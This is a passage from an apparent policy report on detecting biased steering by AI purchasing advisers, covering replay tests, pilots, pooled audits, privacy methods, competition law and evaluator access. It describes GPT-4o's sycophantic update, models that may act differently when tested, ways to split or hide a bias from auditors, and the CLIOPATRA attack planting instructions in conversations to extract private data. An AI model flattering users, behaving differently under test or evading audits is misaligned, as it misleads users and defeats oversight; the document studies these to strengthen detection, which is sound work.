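
A single firm would struggle to run this test because it would need ten years of its own close choices. Rewording each question ten times wouldn't solve the problem, since a model tends to answer every wording alike. For that reason, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, counted six wordings of each question as one piece of evidence. Kaplan also compared two runs of each model to see how much they differed by chance. With 30 questions in six wordings, two runs of an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 points, which is more than the lean in the running example.

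The provider can easily assemble thousands of test questions, but if it always uses the same ones, it may end up training its models to pass them. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, therefore recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of questions and a fresh one.

Replay cannot show effects that build up over a long working relationship. An adviser with access to past orders might recommend supplier A because A has served the firm well before. Each contract it steers to A then lengthens A's record and makes the next recommendation of A more likely. In a replay, every stored question carries a history that arose under the old version, so the new version's recommendations never affect later questions. A similar gap appears in ordinary chat. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) collected 229 conversations in which the first violation of its design requirements came after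 the opening exchange, and replaying only the opening messages would have missed the violations in all of them.

### A pilot in five firms

A pilot gives the new version to a few firms for real work, so it can show how people respond to the advice, but it's a poor way to find a small lean. If five of the 100 firms join the pilot, they make 1,000 close choices a year between them, while the other 95 make 19,000. Having such a large comparison group reduces the number of decisions needed from the pilot firms from 9,800 to about 5,200, but collecting those would still take five years. In one year the pilot could detect a lean of about 4.5 points, and in one month a lean of about 16, which is close to the typical preference that Song and colleagues measured for favoured shopping sites.

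Lasting differences between firms make this worse. If decisions within a firm are correlated at 0.01, as assumed earlier, the purchasing habits of five firms can easily move their average by 2 points. A longer pilot would not remove this effect. The provider could instead send a random 5% of every firm's questions to the new version. The firms' habits would then cancel out, but no firm would use the new version steadily enough to show long-term effects.

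### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT markedly more flattering, it ran a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists such trials among four kinds of check before a launch, along with automated tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and safety tests. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

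OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good, and trial users seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the favourable results. It relied on the results and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers it the biggest mistake of the episode.

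OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It watched the results for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was too flattering. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollout had finished before the evidence came in, so releasing the update gradually protected almost nobody. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

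OpenAI said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but a later New York Times investigation suggests a stronger warning. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that the version known internally as "HH" was too sycophantic. HH won the user trials because people came back more often. In both accounts, the company preferred the trial results to its testers' judgment.

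The pilot failed because flattery improved the model's results. People enjoy flattery, so they rate a flattering model higher and return to it more often. A larger trial would have produced the same wrong answer with more confidence. Ratings of purchasing advice have the same problem. A manager may well give high ratings to a model that keeps recommending an established supplier, because that choice is easy to defend. In Rebholz and colleagues' laboratory market, players trusted biased advice about as much as honest advice. A pilot for an adviser model therefore has to measure how often the model recommends each supplier, regardless of what users think of the advice.

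OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when trial results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some updates early and give feedback. That may help catch faults that people dislike, but volunteers are no more likely than other users to notice a two-point lean.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Staging works much better when a failure is obvious. CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' computers. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out a faulty configuration file for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, and airlines and hospitals were among the organisations hit.

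CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the system, one of which expected 21 inputs while the other supplied only 20. In testing and in several earlier releases, the rule for the 21st input was a wildcard that matched anything, so the software never tried to read it. The July file was the first to require a specific value for that input, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing value.

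The report's sixth finding is that CrowdStrike should have released such files in stages. It already released its main software this way, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike treated the July file as configuration data rather than code, so it skipped those steps. An executive told Congress that the company had been sending out 10 to 12 such files a day, each to all customers at once, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*.

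CrowdStrike now tests each file on a small group of machines, then releases it to larger and larger groups. It waits after each step to see the effect on customers' machines, and withdraws the file if problems appear. If the first group in July had been 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would probably have known within minutes. CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review its code.

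The same stages would not reveal a bias toward supplier A. Small groups and short waits suit security software because one crashed computer proves a fault, but a single contract with A does not prove bias. Withdrawing an update also does not undo its effects. It took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to come back online, and a firm that has signed a contract with A is still bound by it after the provider restores the old model.

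### Expanding in steps and keeping some firms back

After the pilot, the provider gives the update to more firms while the rest stay on the old version. If k of the 100 firms have the new version, comparing them with the others can reveal the two-point lean after about 2,450 / (k(100 − k)) years. In that time, A gains about 9,800 / (100 − k) contracts. These figures leave out the firms' lasting habits, which would make detection slower for any k.

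| Firms on the new version | Firms on the old version | Years until the lean is detectable | Contracts A has gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 5.2 | 103 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.5 | 123 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 196 |
| 80 | 20 | 1.5 | 490 |
| 95 | 5 | 5.2 | 1,960 |

An even split gives the fastest answer, but it still takes a year, which is longer than many versions last. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 that November. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on replay to find a small lean, and the live stages are useful mainly for finding what replay misses. Keeping a group of 20 firms on the old version for a year or two could show whether a lean grows as the adviser and its users adapt to each other.

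The provider also needs a rule for when to halt a release, and it should publish the rule before it sees any results. With 2,000 replayed questions and 10% disagreement, chance alone will move A's share by more than 1.4 points in one out of 20 harmless updates. A rule could halt the release when the share moves by more than that. If the provider checks 20 suppliers this way, each on its own set of questions, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the checks will halt a harmless update. Correcting for this requires a stricter threshold and about 3,700 questions per supplier, which costs a little over $1,000 per update.

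A halt should lead to an inspection, since the new version may be better at judging suppliers. *RADE* likewise treats changed answers in general as a way to identify requests that somebody should look at.

### Who could stop a release

The provider can act fastest, and for all customers at once. But it loses money and falls behind competitors while it delays an update, and in April 2025 OpenAI released one after overruling people who had doubts about it.

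Customers can refuse updates themselves. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that each firm write down what the model must do, test every new version against that list, and block any version that fails. In a small trial with 25 programming prompts, they found changes in output format that overall scores would have hidden. However, they had no principled way to set the pass marks, and they warn that strict ones cause false alarms while lenient ones let faults through. A firm's own tests would catch a broken format more easily than a two-point bias. Firms may also not want to block a model that steers them toward higher prices.

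A regulator has neither of these conflicts of interest, but it would rarely have the data in time to stop a release itself. It could require the provider to halt a release automatically when the published rule is met, and to get the regulator's consent before restarting. That would take the decision away from the people under pressure to launch. The regulator would also need a record of past decisions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model, its prompts or its search ranking changes, which also helps firms document why they accepted or reversed each update.

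### Delayed fixes and retired versions

Every stage also delays useful changes. In the TechTarget report, CrowdStrike's executive warns that customers who wait for updates lack the newest information about threats. CrowdStrike's *default_content_update_policy* settings are one compromise. They let customers take most kinds of content early, delay it by up to 72 hours, pause it or pin a version, but customers cannot pause content that the company classes as critical to the system. An AI provider could similarly release security fixes to everyone and run the replay the same day. OpenAI's Sunday-night change to GPT-4o's instructions was an emergency fix of this kind, and few people would have wanted it to wait for a pilot.

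Waiting to update also delays ordinary improvements. Suppose, as before, that each firm makes 800 clear choices a year and the new version would get half a percentage point more of them right. If 95 firms wait a year, together they make 380 avoidable mistakes, nearly as many as the 400 contracts at stake. If they wait only a month, they make about 32.

Pinning requires the provider to keep servers running for every old version, and each version keeps its known weaknesses. Firms would also prefer that others try an update first. If most of them pin, the early group will consist of volunteers, who may differ from the rest of the market.

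Customers can stay on an old version only if the model name they use refers to a fixed version. OpenAI changed the model behind its "chat-latest" name on 7 October 2026 and recommends its named GPT-6 models for production use. The model behind a specific-looking name can also change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two tests of GPT-5 through its developer interface. In August 2025, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. Different teams ran the two tests, but GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, which suggests that GPT-5 had changed.

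Customers cannot stay on a pinned version indefinitely, because providers eventually retire it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, though it may move faster for safety or legal reasons. Its schedule in November 2026 gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months. GPT-5 was due to shut down on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after its release. Some customers, mainly large firms, may be able to keep a model longer by paying for dedicated capacity.

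A slow drift is hard to detect in sixteen months. A lean that grows by half a point a year reaches only about 0.7 points in that time, and detecting it takes about 17,600 replayed questions instead of 2,000. Firms and auditors can reduce this problem by saving the old version's answers to a fixed set of questions before the shutdown, then asking any later model the same questions.

### Ways around the stages

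A provider could split the two-point lean into four updates of half a point each. A 2,000-question replay would flag each one only about 11% of the time, compared with 5% for a harmless update, and reliable detection would take about 31,000 questions. As with slow drift, the remedy is to compare each version with a fixed original. Differences between versions do accumulate, but perhaps slowly. Xu and Wu found that 12% of knowledge answers changed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, only slightly more than at each single update. At that rate, it would take about 2,300 questions to detect the full two-point lean. The GPT-4o case is another reason to test the combined effect of updates, since each of its changes had passed testing on its own.

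Changes can also skip staged release because of how they are labeled. If the rules exempt experiments on up to 5% of customers, 20 experiments with the same hidden instruction can reach the whole market. A regulator could prevent this by counting everyone exposed to similar changes and limiting how long an experiment may run. The faulty CrowdStrike file skipped staging because of its category, and a rule that covers "model updates" but leaves out hidden instructions or search sources would create the same gap. Fast-tracked security fixes need a check afterwards because other changes could be labeled as security fixes.

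Steering is hardest to catch when it appears only under conditions the pilot lacks. If the model favours A only in an industry to which ten of the 100 firms belong, a random pilot of five firms will include none of the ten 58% of the time. A model's behaviour can also depend on such conditions without anyone intending it. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and then asked it about unrelated choices, such as whether to seek more resources than a task needed. When the model reasoned before answering, it differed from one trained on sound advice by only about 1 point. With reasoning switched off, the difference was 30 points. A vendor that ran its pilot with reasoning on and later switched it off to save money could release a change in the model's behaviour that nobody had seen.

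A provider can test an update under known conditions by piloting it with firms from every industry and replaying questions under every setting that customers use. But these tests cannot cover every condition, because models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use and behave differently.

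## Finding steering by pooling data from many customers

A pooled audit examines a model's advice using records from many of its business customers. It looks at the advice customers received, so it can catch a lean that appears only in real use, which a replay or a pilot might miss. It needs many customers because detecting a two-point shift requires 9,800 close choices per group. One firm would take 49 years to make that many, while the whole market makes them in six months.

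### How the audit works

Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down which decisions count as comparable. These could be close choices, in which both suppliers meet every stated requirement and their prices differ by less than 3%. The adviser model shouldn't decide which choices are close, because if it labelled its doubtful recommendations of supplier A as clear ones, the audit would leave out the steered decisions.

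For each decision, the auditor records the date, the model version, the question with both offers, the model's recommendation, the firm's choice, and the outcome, such as whether the goods arrived on time. The auditor has to record recommendations and choices separately because managers sometimes overrule the model. If managers follow the model 80% of the time and otherwise pick each supplier equally often, a two-point lean in the recommendations becomes a 1.6-point lean in the contracts. Detecting the smaller lean takes about 15,300 decisions per group instead of 9,800. The auditor should therefore look for the lean in the recommendations and use the contracts to measure the harm.

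The next step is to adjust for legitimate reasons to prefer A. A common way is to fit an equation such as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × price gap + c × delivery gap + d × version

where P is the probability that the model recommends A, and version is 0 before an update and 1 after it. The terms with b and c account for A being cheaper or more punctual. What remains, d, is the change in the model's preference between equally good offers. In the running example, d is about 0.08, which is ln(0.52/0.48).

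An auditor can adjust for too much. Suppose the adviser gives each supplier a quality score and steers customers to A by inflating A's score. If the auditor adds the scores to the equation, they will explain A's extra recommendations and d will fall to zero. The auditor should adjust only for facts that come from sources other than the adviser, such as prices and delivery dates.

The auditor estimates d by comparing the same firms before and after an update. If some firms use a different adviser, the auditor can also check whether A's share changed at those firms.

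Finally, the auditor looks for a common beneficiary. A real market may have hundreds of suppliers, and several may have the same owner. Company registers and lists of the provider's investors and advertisers can reveal such links. But testing many suppliers, like testing many possible dates, requires a correction for false alarms. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among 50 suppliers raises the number of decisions needed in each group to about 21,300. Alternatively, the auditor can search half of the firms' records for the strongest suspect and test only that supplier on the other half. Fifty firms make 10,000 close choices a year, so a year of records on each side of the update would make the second half just large enough.

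### When supplier A has simply improved

Suppose A opens a second warehouse on 1 July, the day the provider updates the model, and its late deliveries fall from 6% to 4%. An honest adviser that learned of the change would recommend A more often, and A's share of close choices might rise from 50% to 52%. The adjustment for delivery wouldn't remove this effect until the delivery records reflected the improvement, which would take months. A simple comparison of A's share before and after the update would therefore make the improvement look like steering.

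Other data can separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | If A improved | If the model was steered |
|---|---|---|
| A's share at firms with other advisers | Rises too | Stays the same |
| Old questions put to both model versions | Both choose A equally often | The new version chooses A more often |
| A's late deliveries | Fall | Stay the same |
| Close choices where delivery time doesn't matter | A gains nothing | A still gains |

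The auditor can get an answer fairly quickly from delivery outcomes. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 6% to 4% takes about 1,860 deliveries per group. A wins roughly 10,000 contracts a year in this market, so at one delivery per contract the auditor would have enough data within ten weeks, while a single firm would need almost 19 years to collect as much.

In the running example, the auditor has no other advisers to compare the model with. Under the 25% cap discussed earlier, the auditor could subtract the change at the other 75 firms from the change at the firms the model advises. Chance affects both changes, though, so the test would need about 2.6 years of records from before the update and another 2.6 years from after it, which is much slower than replaying old questions.

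Both explanations can be true at once. A may have improved while the model exaggerates the improvement, in which case the auditor has to estimate how much of the two points A earned.

### What the provider can do with its own records

A provider already holds its customers' questions and the model's answers, unless a contract requires it to delete them. But there are millions of these conversations, and they contain business secrets. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic summarises such conversations without having staff read them.

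A model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as the task, leaving out private details. Software then groups notes with similar meanings. A second model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. Another model removes any summary that still contains private information, and analysts see only what remains.

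In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio identified the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a year of close choices in the running example would cost about $10 to analyse. Clio has already found patterns that were invisible in single conversations. In one case, many accounts were abusing the service in an organised way by asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

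The results in the Clio paper excluded business customers, but Anthropic has since applied similar methods to them. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) covers a million exchanges from August 2025. These were sampled from customers who made up about half of the direct use of Anthropic's API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. In 77% of the exchanges, the customer mostly handed the task to Claude instead of working through it with Claude. By June 2026, Anthropic had replaced its seven-day samples with continuous daily ones that included API traffic (Anthropic, 2026). Daily samples would suit an audit well because they show when a change began. Both reports describe how people use Claude, but neither measures which suppliers it recommends.

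Clio in its usual form would be poorly suited to that question. It treats anything that identifies a specific organisation as private, so it would tend to remove supplier A's name. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss some clusters about organisations for this reason.

A multiple-choice question would work better. For each conversation, a model could record whether the adviser recommended A, the rival or neither. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the system tallies such answers. The question must include "neither" as an option because, as the appendix warns, Claude will make a judgment about every conversation if the question requires one, even when there is little evidence.

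Reading errors would make the lean harder to detect. If the model misread 6% of recommendations in each direction, a two-point lean would look like 1.76 points, and detecting it would take about 12,700 decisions per group. The error rate for this task is unknown, since the 94% figure is for topics, not recommendations. A reading model biased towards A could also count hesitant answers as recommendations of A. Using the same reading model for the old and new records would remove much of that error.

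Even if the provider read its records perfectly, it would have only part of the evidence. It doesn't see which supplier a firm chose or whether the goods arrived on time. Some API records come from the middle of a longer exchange. If a firm uses a vendor's purchasing product, the provider may know the vendor but not the firm. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio cannot prove a pattern is absent, so finding no steering would be weak evidence that the model is neutral.

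*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on a pilot in which three outside research groups used the system to study roughly 250,000 conversations each. One of them, the evaluation organisation METR, got a sample from before and after a model release so that it could compare the two periods. An audit for steering needs the same before-and-after comparison. But the pilot included no business accounts, and Anthropic found it slow and expensive to run. Access for outside evaluators usually covers other things. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists types of access that include model internals, training data and computing infrastructure, but not customers' records.

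Summaries can also leak secrets. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio. They planted conversations that resembled a target's and contained instructions to reveal the target's details. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the invented target conversations, and they were almost never wrong. A firm might use the same attack to learn about a competitor's suppliers.

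Anthropic considers such an attack impractical because the company announces a study's dates only afterwards and the planted conversations would have to be selected in random sampling. Privacy testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks on the pilot's published results and could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not cover attackers who learn the study's design from the outside researchers. Tallies of recommendations should be safer than written summaries because they contain no free text where a secret could appear.

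### What regulators can demand

A regulator could combine records from several providers and from the firms themselves. Financial regulators have the most relevant powers, although they designed those powers for outages and security failures.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires every financial firm to keep a register of its contracts with technology providers and make it available to its regulator. A pooled audit would begin with these registers, because they show which firms use which provider. When a service supports a critical function, the contract must also let the firm and its regulator inspect and audit the provider.

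European authorities can go further with providers that they designate as critical to the financial system. They can demand the information they need for their oversight and inspect premises. If a provider refuses, they can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all sell access to AI models, but no company that mainly develops models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

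It is less clear that these powers cover the content of advice. The authorities oversee how a provider manages technology risk, and a provider could argue that a small preference in its recommendations is not a technology risk. A bank's own regulator would probably find it easier to ask the bank for its records.

Britain's regime for critical third parties took effect in January 2025. The Treasury designates the providers that the regime covers, and financial regulators can then demand information from them, commission expert reports and open investigations. A year later the Treasury had not designated any, and a House of Commons committee urged it to do so.

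Regulators also collect little of the data they would need. The FSB found that most reporting on AI is voluntary. A few authorities survey firms about correlated behaviour, but they ask firms to rank it against other risks, so the surveys give an auditor no data on individual decisions.

Neither regime would help if the 100 firms in the running example were manufacturers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies in most industries to supply information for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In 2024 it sent such orders to eight companies connected with personalised pricing. The FTC needs clearance from the White House budget office to send the same questions to ten or more companies. So it could get the recommendations from one provider fairly easily, but collecting purchasing records from 100 customers would take longer.

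### How customers could pool records privately

Customers know which supplier they chose and how the delivery went, and a group of them may use several advisers. They could form a consortium to run the audit or ask an independent trust to do it. They would mainly worry about exposing their purchases to competitors.

Secure computation lets firms calculate a total without showing anyone their individual figures. Suppose a firm awarded 104 contracts to A. Its software splits that number into three random-looking parts, such as 5,012, −3,177 and −1,731, and sends each part to a different organisation. Every other firm does the same. Each organisation adds up the parts it receives, and adding the three sums gives the market total. No organisation can work out any firm's number unless all three cooperate.

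The total can still reveal one firm's figure. If the other 99 firms share theirs, they can subtract them from the total. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the published result. The strength of the protection depends on ε (epsilon). Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and 1.1 at ε = 0.1, so smaller values give stronger privacy. Tamkin and colleagues say this method is hard to apply to Clio's written summaries, but it works well for counts.

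A common version adds noise with a standard deviation of

√2 × s / ε

where s is the most that one record can change the result. Suppose the consortium publishes only the change in A's contracts from the year before an update to the year after it. Steering adds 400, and chance alone moves the figure by about 100 (one standard deviation). To keep an 80% chance of detecting the lean, the combined standard deviation must stay below 400/2.8, or 143. That leaves room for added noise of about 102 contracts, since √(143² − 100²) ≈ 102.

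| What the noise hides, at ε = 1 | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of detecting the two-point lean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 contracts | 98% |
| Any one contract | 1.4 contracts | 98% |
| All of one firm's purchases, with its yearly change capped at 40 | 57 contracts | 94% |
| All of one firm's purchases, without a cap | 283 contracts | 18% |

Hiding a single contract is very easy, but hiding everything about a firm is much harder, because a firm with 200 close choices could in principle change the total by 200. The cap solves most of this problem by counting no firm's change as more than 40 contracts in either direction. Chance usually moves a firm's figure by only about ten, so the cap rarely takes effect. The cap also limits how far a dishonest firm can distort the result by submitting false numbers, which nobody can see and check under secure computation.

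Firms' data is harder to protect when the consortium has to search for an unknown beneficiary. If it publishes results for 20 suppliers and divides ε = 1 equally among them, each result gets ε = 0.05. Hiding a whole firm then requires noise of about 1,130 contracts per supplier, even with the cap, which would hide a shift of 400 contracts. The consortium could still search if it hid only individual contracts, because each contract goes to just one supplier.

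### Missing records and trade secrets

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their questions and answers. The Clio study excluded these customers. If 40 of the 100 firms had such contracts, the other 60 would make 12,000 close choices a year. The provider would then need about ten months of records on each side of an update instead of six.

These contracts can also hide steering. If the model favored A only at those 40 firms, A would gain 160 contracts and the provider would have no record of it. The provider could count each recommendation before deleting the text, if the contract allows it. The firms could also keep their own records and give them to a consortium.

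Firms have their own reasons to withhold records. Suppliers often require buyers to keep the terms of an offer secret. An audit needs only the percentage gap between two offers, not the actual prices, but someone at each firm still has to extract the data. If that takes 40 hours per firm, the total across the market is 4,000 hours, or ten for every contract that the steering moved.

### RealPage and the limits of competition law

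Competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other, even through an intermediary. The American case against RealPage, the rent-pricing company described earlier, shows how this could affect an audit. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the government's concern is that combining current, detailed and sensitive data with a common pricing logic can weaken competition and raise prices.

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025 that would stop RealPage from using competitors' nonpublic data to set rents. According to the Justice Department, the company could still train its models on such data if they were at least 12 months old and did not come from active leases. It could not survey the market for sensitive information to use in its pricing products. According to Real Estate News (2025), RealPage also could not use geographic models narrower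 than a state and would have to accept a court-appointed monitor.

Restrictions on landlords show that combining data doesn't automatically make them safe to share. In January 2025, the Justice Department (2025) proposed terms that would bar the landlord Cortland from using outside pricing software that pools information from Cortland properties with different owners. In a judgment for another rental company, the department counts past data as competitively sensitive, along with data that reveal something only when combined with other properties' data.

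Observers disagree about how strict the RealPage settlement is. The American Antitrust Institute's *Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) questions whether the terms would end the sharing of sensitive information. A critic quoted by the property news site Bisnow calls the deal "a green light for a lot of collaboration through an intermediary". If so, a consortium that used year-old records might face little legal risk. But the settlement would bind only RealPage, and an audit of an adviser model differs from a service that recommends prices.

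If a consortium did adopt the 12-month rule, it would find steering a year later. Suppose the lean begins on 1 July. With six months of new records, the consortium can detect it by the end of December, when A has gained 200 contracts. If those records must first be a year old, the consortium can't run the same test until the following December, when A has gained 600. A rule against analysis below state level would also hide a lean that affects only one city.

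American agencies once offered clearer guidance for health care. They generally considered exchanges of price information safe if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five contributors, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, so meeting those conditions no longer guarantees safety.

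A consortium can still reduce the risk by publishing only how the model's recommendations changed, without prices or any firm's purchases. It should also let each firm decide alone how to respond. If 100 competitors learned that the model favoured A and agreed to stop buying from A, they could face a complaint alleging an illegal boycott.

### Ways to defeat a pooled audit

A provider that selects the records can leave out the revealing ones. In the earlier example of a conditional shift, all the steering happened in one tenth of the close choices. If the provider claimed those records were corrupted and withheld them, the remaining 18,000 would look neutral.

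The auditor can check for missing records by choosing contracts at random from the firms' ledgers and asking the provider for its records of the matching advice. If a tenth of the records are missing, a sample of 30 contracts has a 96% chance of including at least one with a missing record. This check fails for firms with zero-retention agreements, unless they keep their own copies of the advice.

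Advice from outside the logged system can also contaminate the comparison group. Suppose the auditor compares users of the steered model with firms that officially use another one, but buyers at those other firms consult the steered model on their phones for a third of their choices. The difference between the groups would then shrink from 2 points to 1.3, and the test would need about 22,000 decisions per group. Asking buyers whether they do this may help, though many would hesitate to admit breaking company policy.

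Someone could also dilute the evidence by sending the model fake questions. If they added 20,000 invented close choices with neutral answers to the market's 20,000 real ones after the update, the measured lean would fall to one point. This would cost about $144 at the token prices used earlier. Random sampling gives less protection here than in Anthropic's studies because a narrow purchasing market has much less traffic. The auditor should therefore count only questions that match a real purchase.

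The hardest lean to find may be one that benefits many suppliers a little. If the extra 400 contracts went to 40 companies, each would gain ten a year. With 500 close choices a year per company, it would take about 20 years of records on each side to detect the lean toward any one company. Combining the 40 companies' results restores the original signal, but the auditor has to know what connects them. They might have the same owner, use the same advertising agency or rent computing power from the provider. Testing 1,000 possible groupings takes about 30,000 decisions per group, or 18 months of the market's records on each side, so a broad search is feasible if the link appears in data the auditor can get.

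## Who audits the provider, with what access, and who pays

The provider holds much of the evidence that a pooled audit needs. An outside auditor can examine it only if the provider agrees or a law requires the provider to share it. If the provider pays the auditor, it can hire a different one after an unwelcome finding.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. At higher levels, the auditor has more time and access and takes less on trust. Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are rough.

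| Level | Time and access | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of training data and logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas nobody sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
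| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine any decision, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 only level 1 was in use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if heavy investment began soon.

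Even a level 1 audit could find the lean toward supplier A in the running example. The auditor would run the paired replay of about 2,000 questions described earlier. If the new version chose supplier A two percentage points more often, that would be good evidence of the lean, whatever else the provider was hiding. But at this level the auditor takes the provider's word for which model its customers use.

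At level 2, the auditor checks that the tested model is the deployed one and can search samples of the training data for the cause of a lean. This access should be enough to show that customers were exposed to an accidental lean. Certifying that a model does not steer is much harder. Level 2 assumes that the company is not deceiving the auditor, so a clean result is weak evidence against deliberate steering, and a buyer worried about that would want at least level 3.

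Even level 4 would not show which supplier each firm chose or what changes a vendor makes to a purchasing product built on the model. Brundage and colleagues describe a related problem, configuration drift, in which later changes to the system around a model make an audit outdated.

The scope of the proposed audits is also a problem. They check a company's safety claims and compare its practice with its own policies, the law and industry standards. An accidental bias in the model could count as unintended behaviour, one of the proposal's four categories of risk, but deliberate steering by the provider doesn't fit neatly into any of them. And if the provider has never promised to treat its customers' suppliers neutrally, the auditor has no such claim to check.

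### METR at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders see more and report what they conclude. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

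METR's six-member team at Anthropic has company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

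These terms followed a dispute. The Indian Express article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

The term on customer data matters most for a pooled audit, and press accounts of it differ. Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* and NDTV also list customer data as withheld. But CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists it among what Anthropic can redact from METR's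 reports, which would allow METR to study the data without publishing it.

It seems more likely that METR can't see customer data at all than that it can see the data but not publish it. Infobae and Clubic, which follow the announcement closely, both distinguish information METR can't see from information it can't publish. If they are right, METR can test Anthropic's models with invented purchasing questions and compare versions, but it can't count how often the model recommended a particular supplier to real customers. It would probably miss a bias that appears only when a request contains some detail the invented questions lack.

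Providers have good reason to withhold customer data from evaluators, because the records contain other companies' secrets and evaluators can be hacked too. METR disclosed two notable security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of an API key, a credential that gives software access to a service.

METR could do most of a pooled audit without seeing any conversations. In Anthropic's earlier pilot for outside researchers, the three groups received no transcripts and no names of users or organisations. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* counts 2,077 rows of aggregate data in the published results. METR could write the question about which supplier the adviser recommended and receive only monthly counts for each model version. Anthropic would have to extend the system to business customers, and their contracts would have to allow it.

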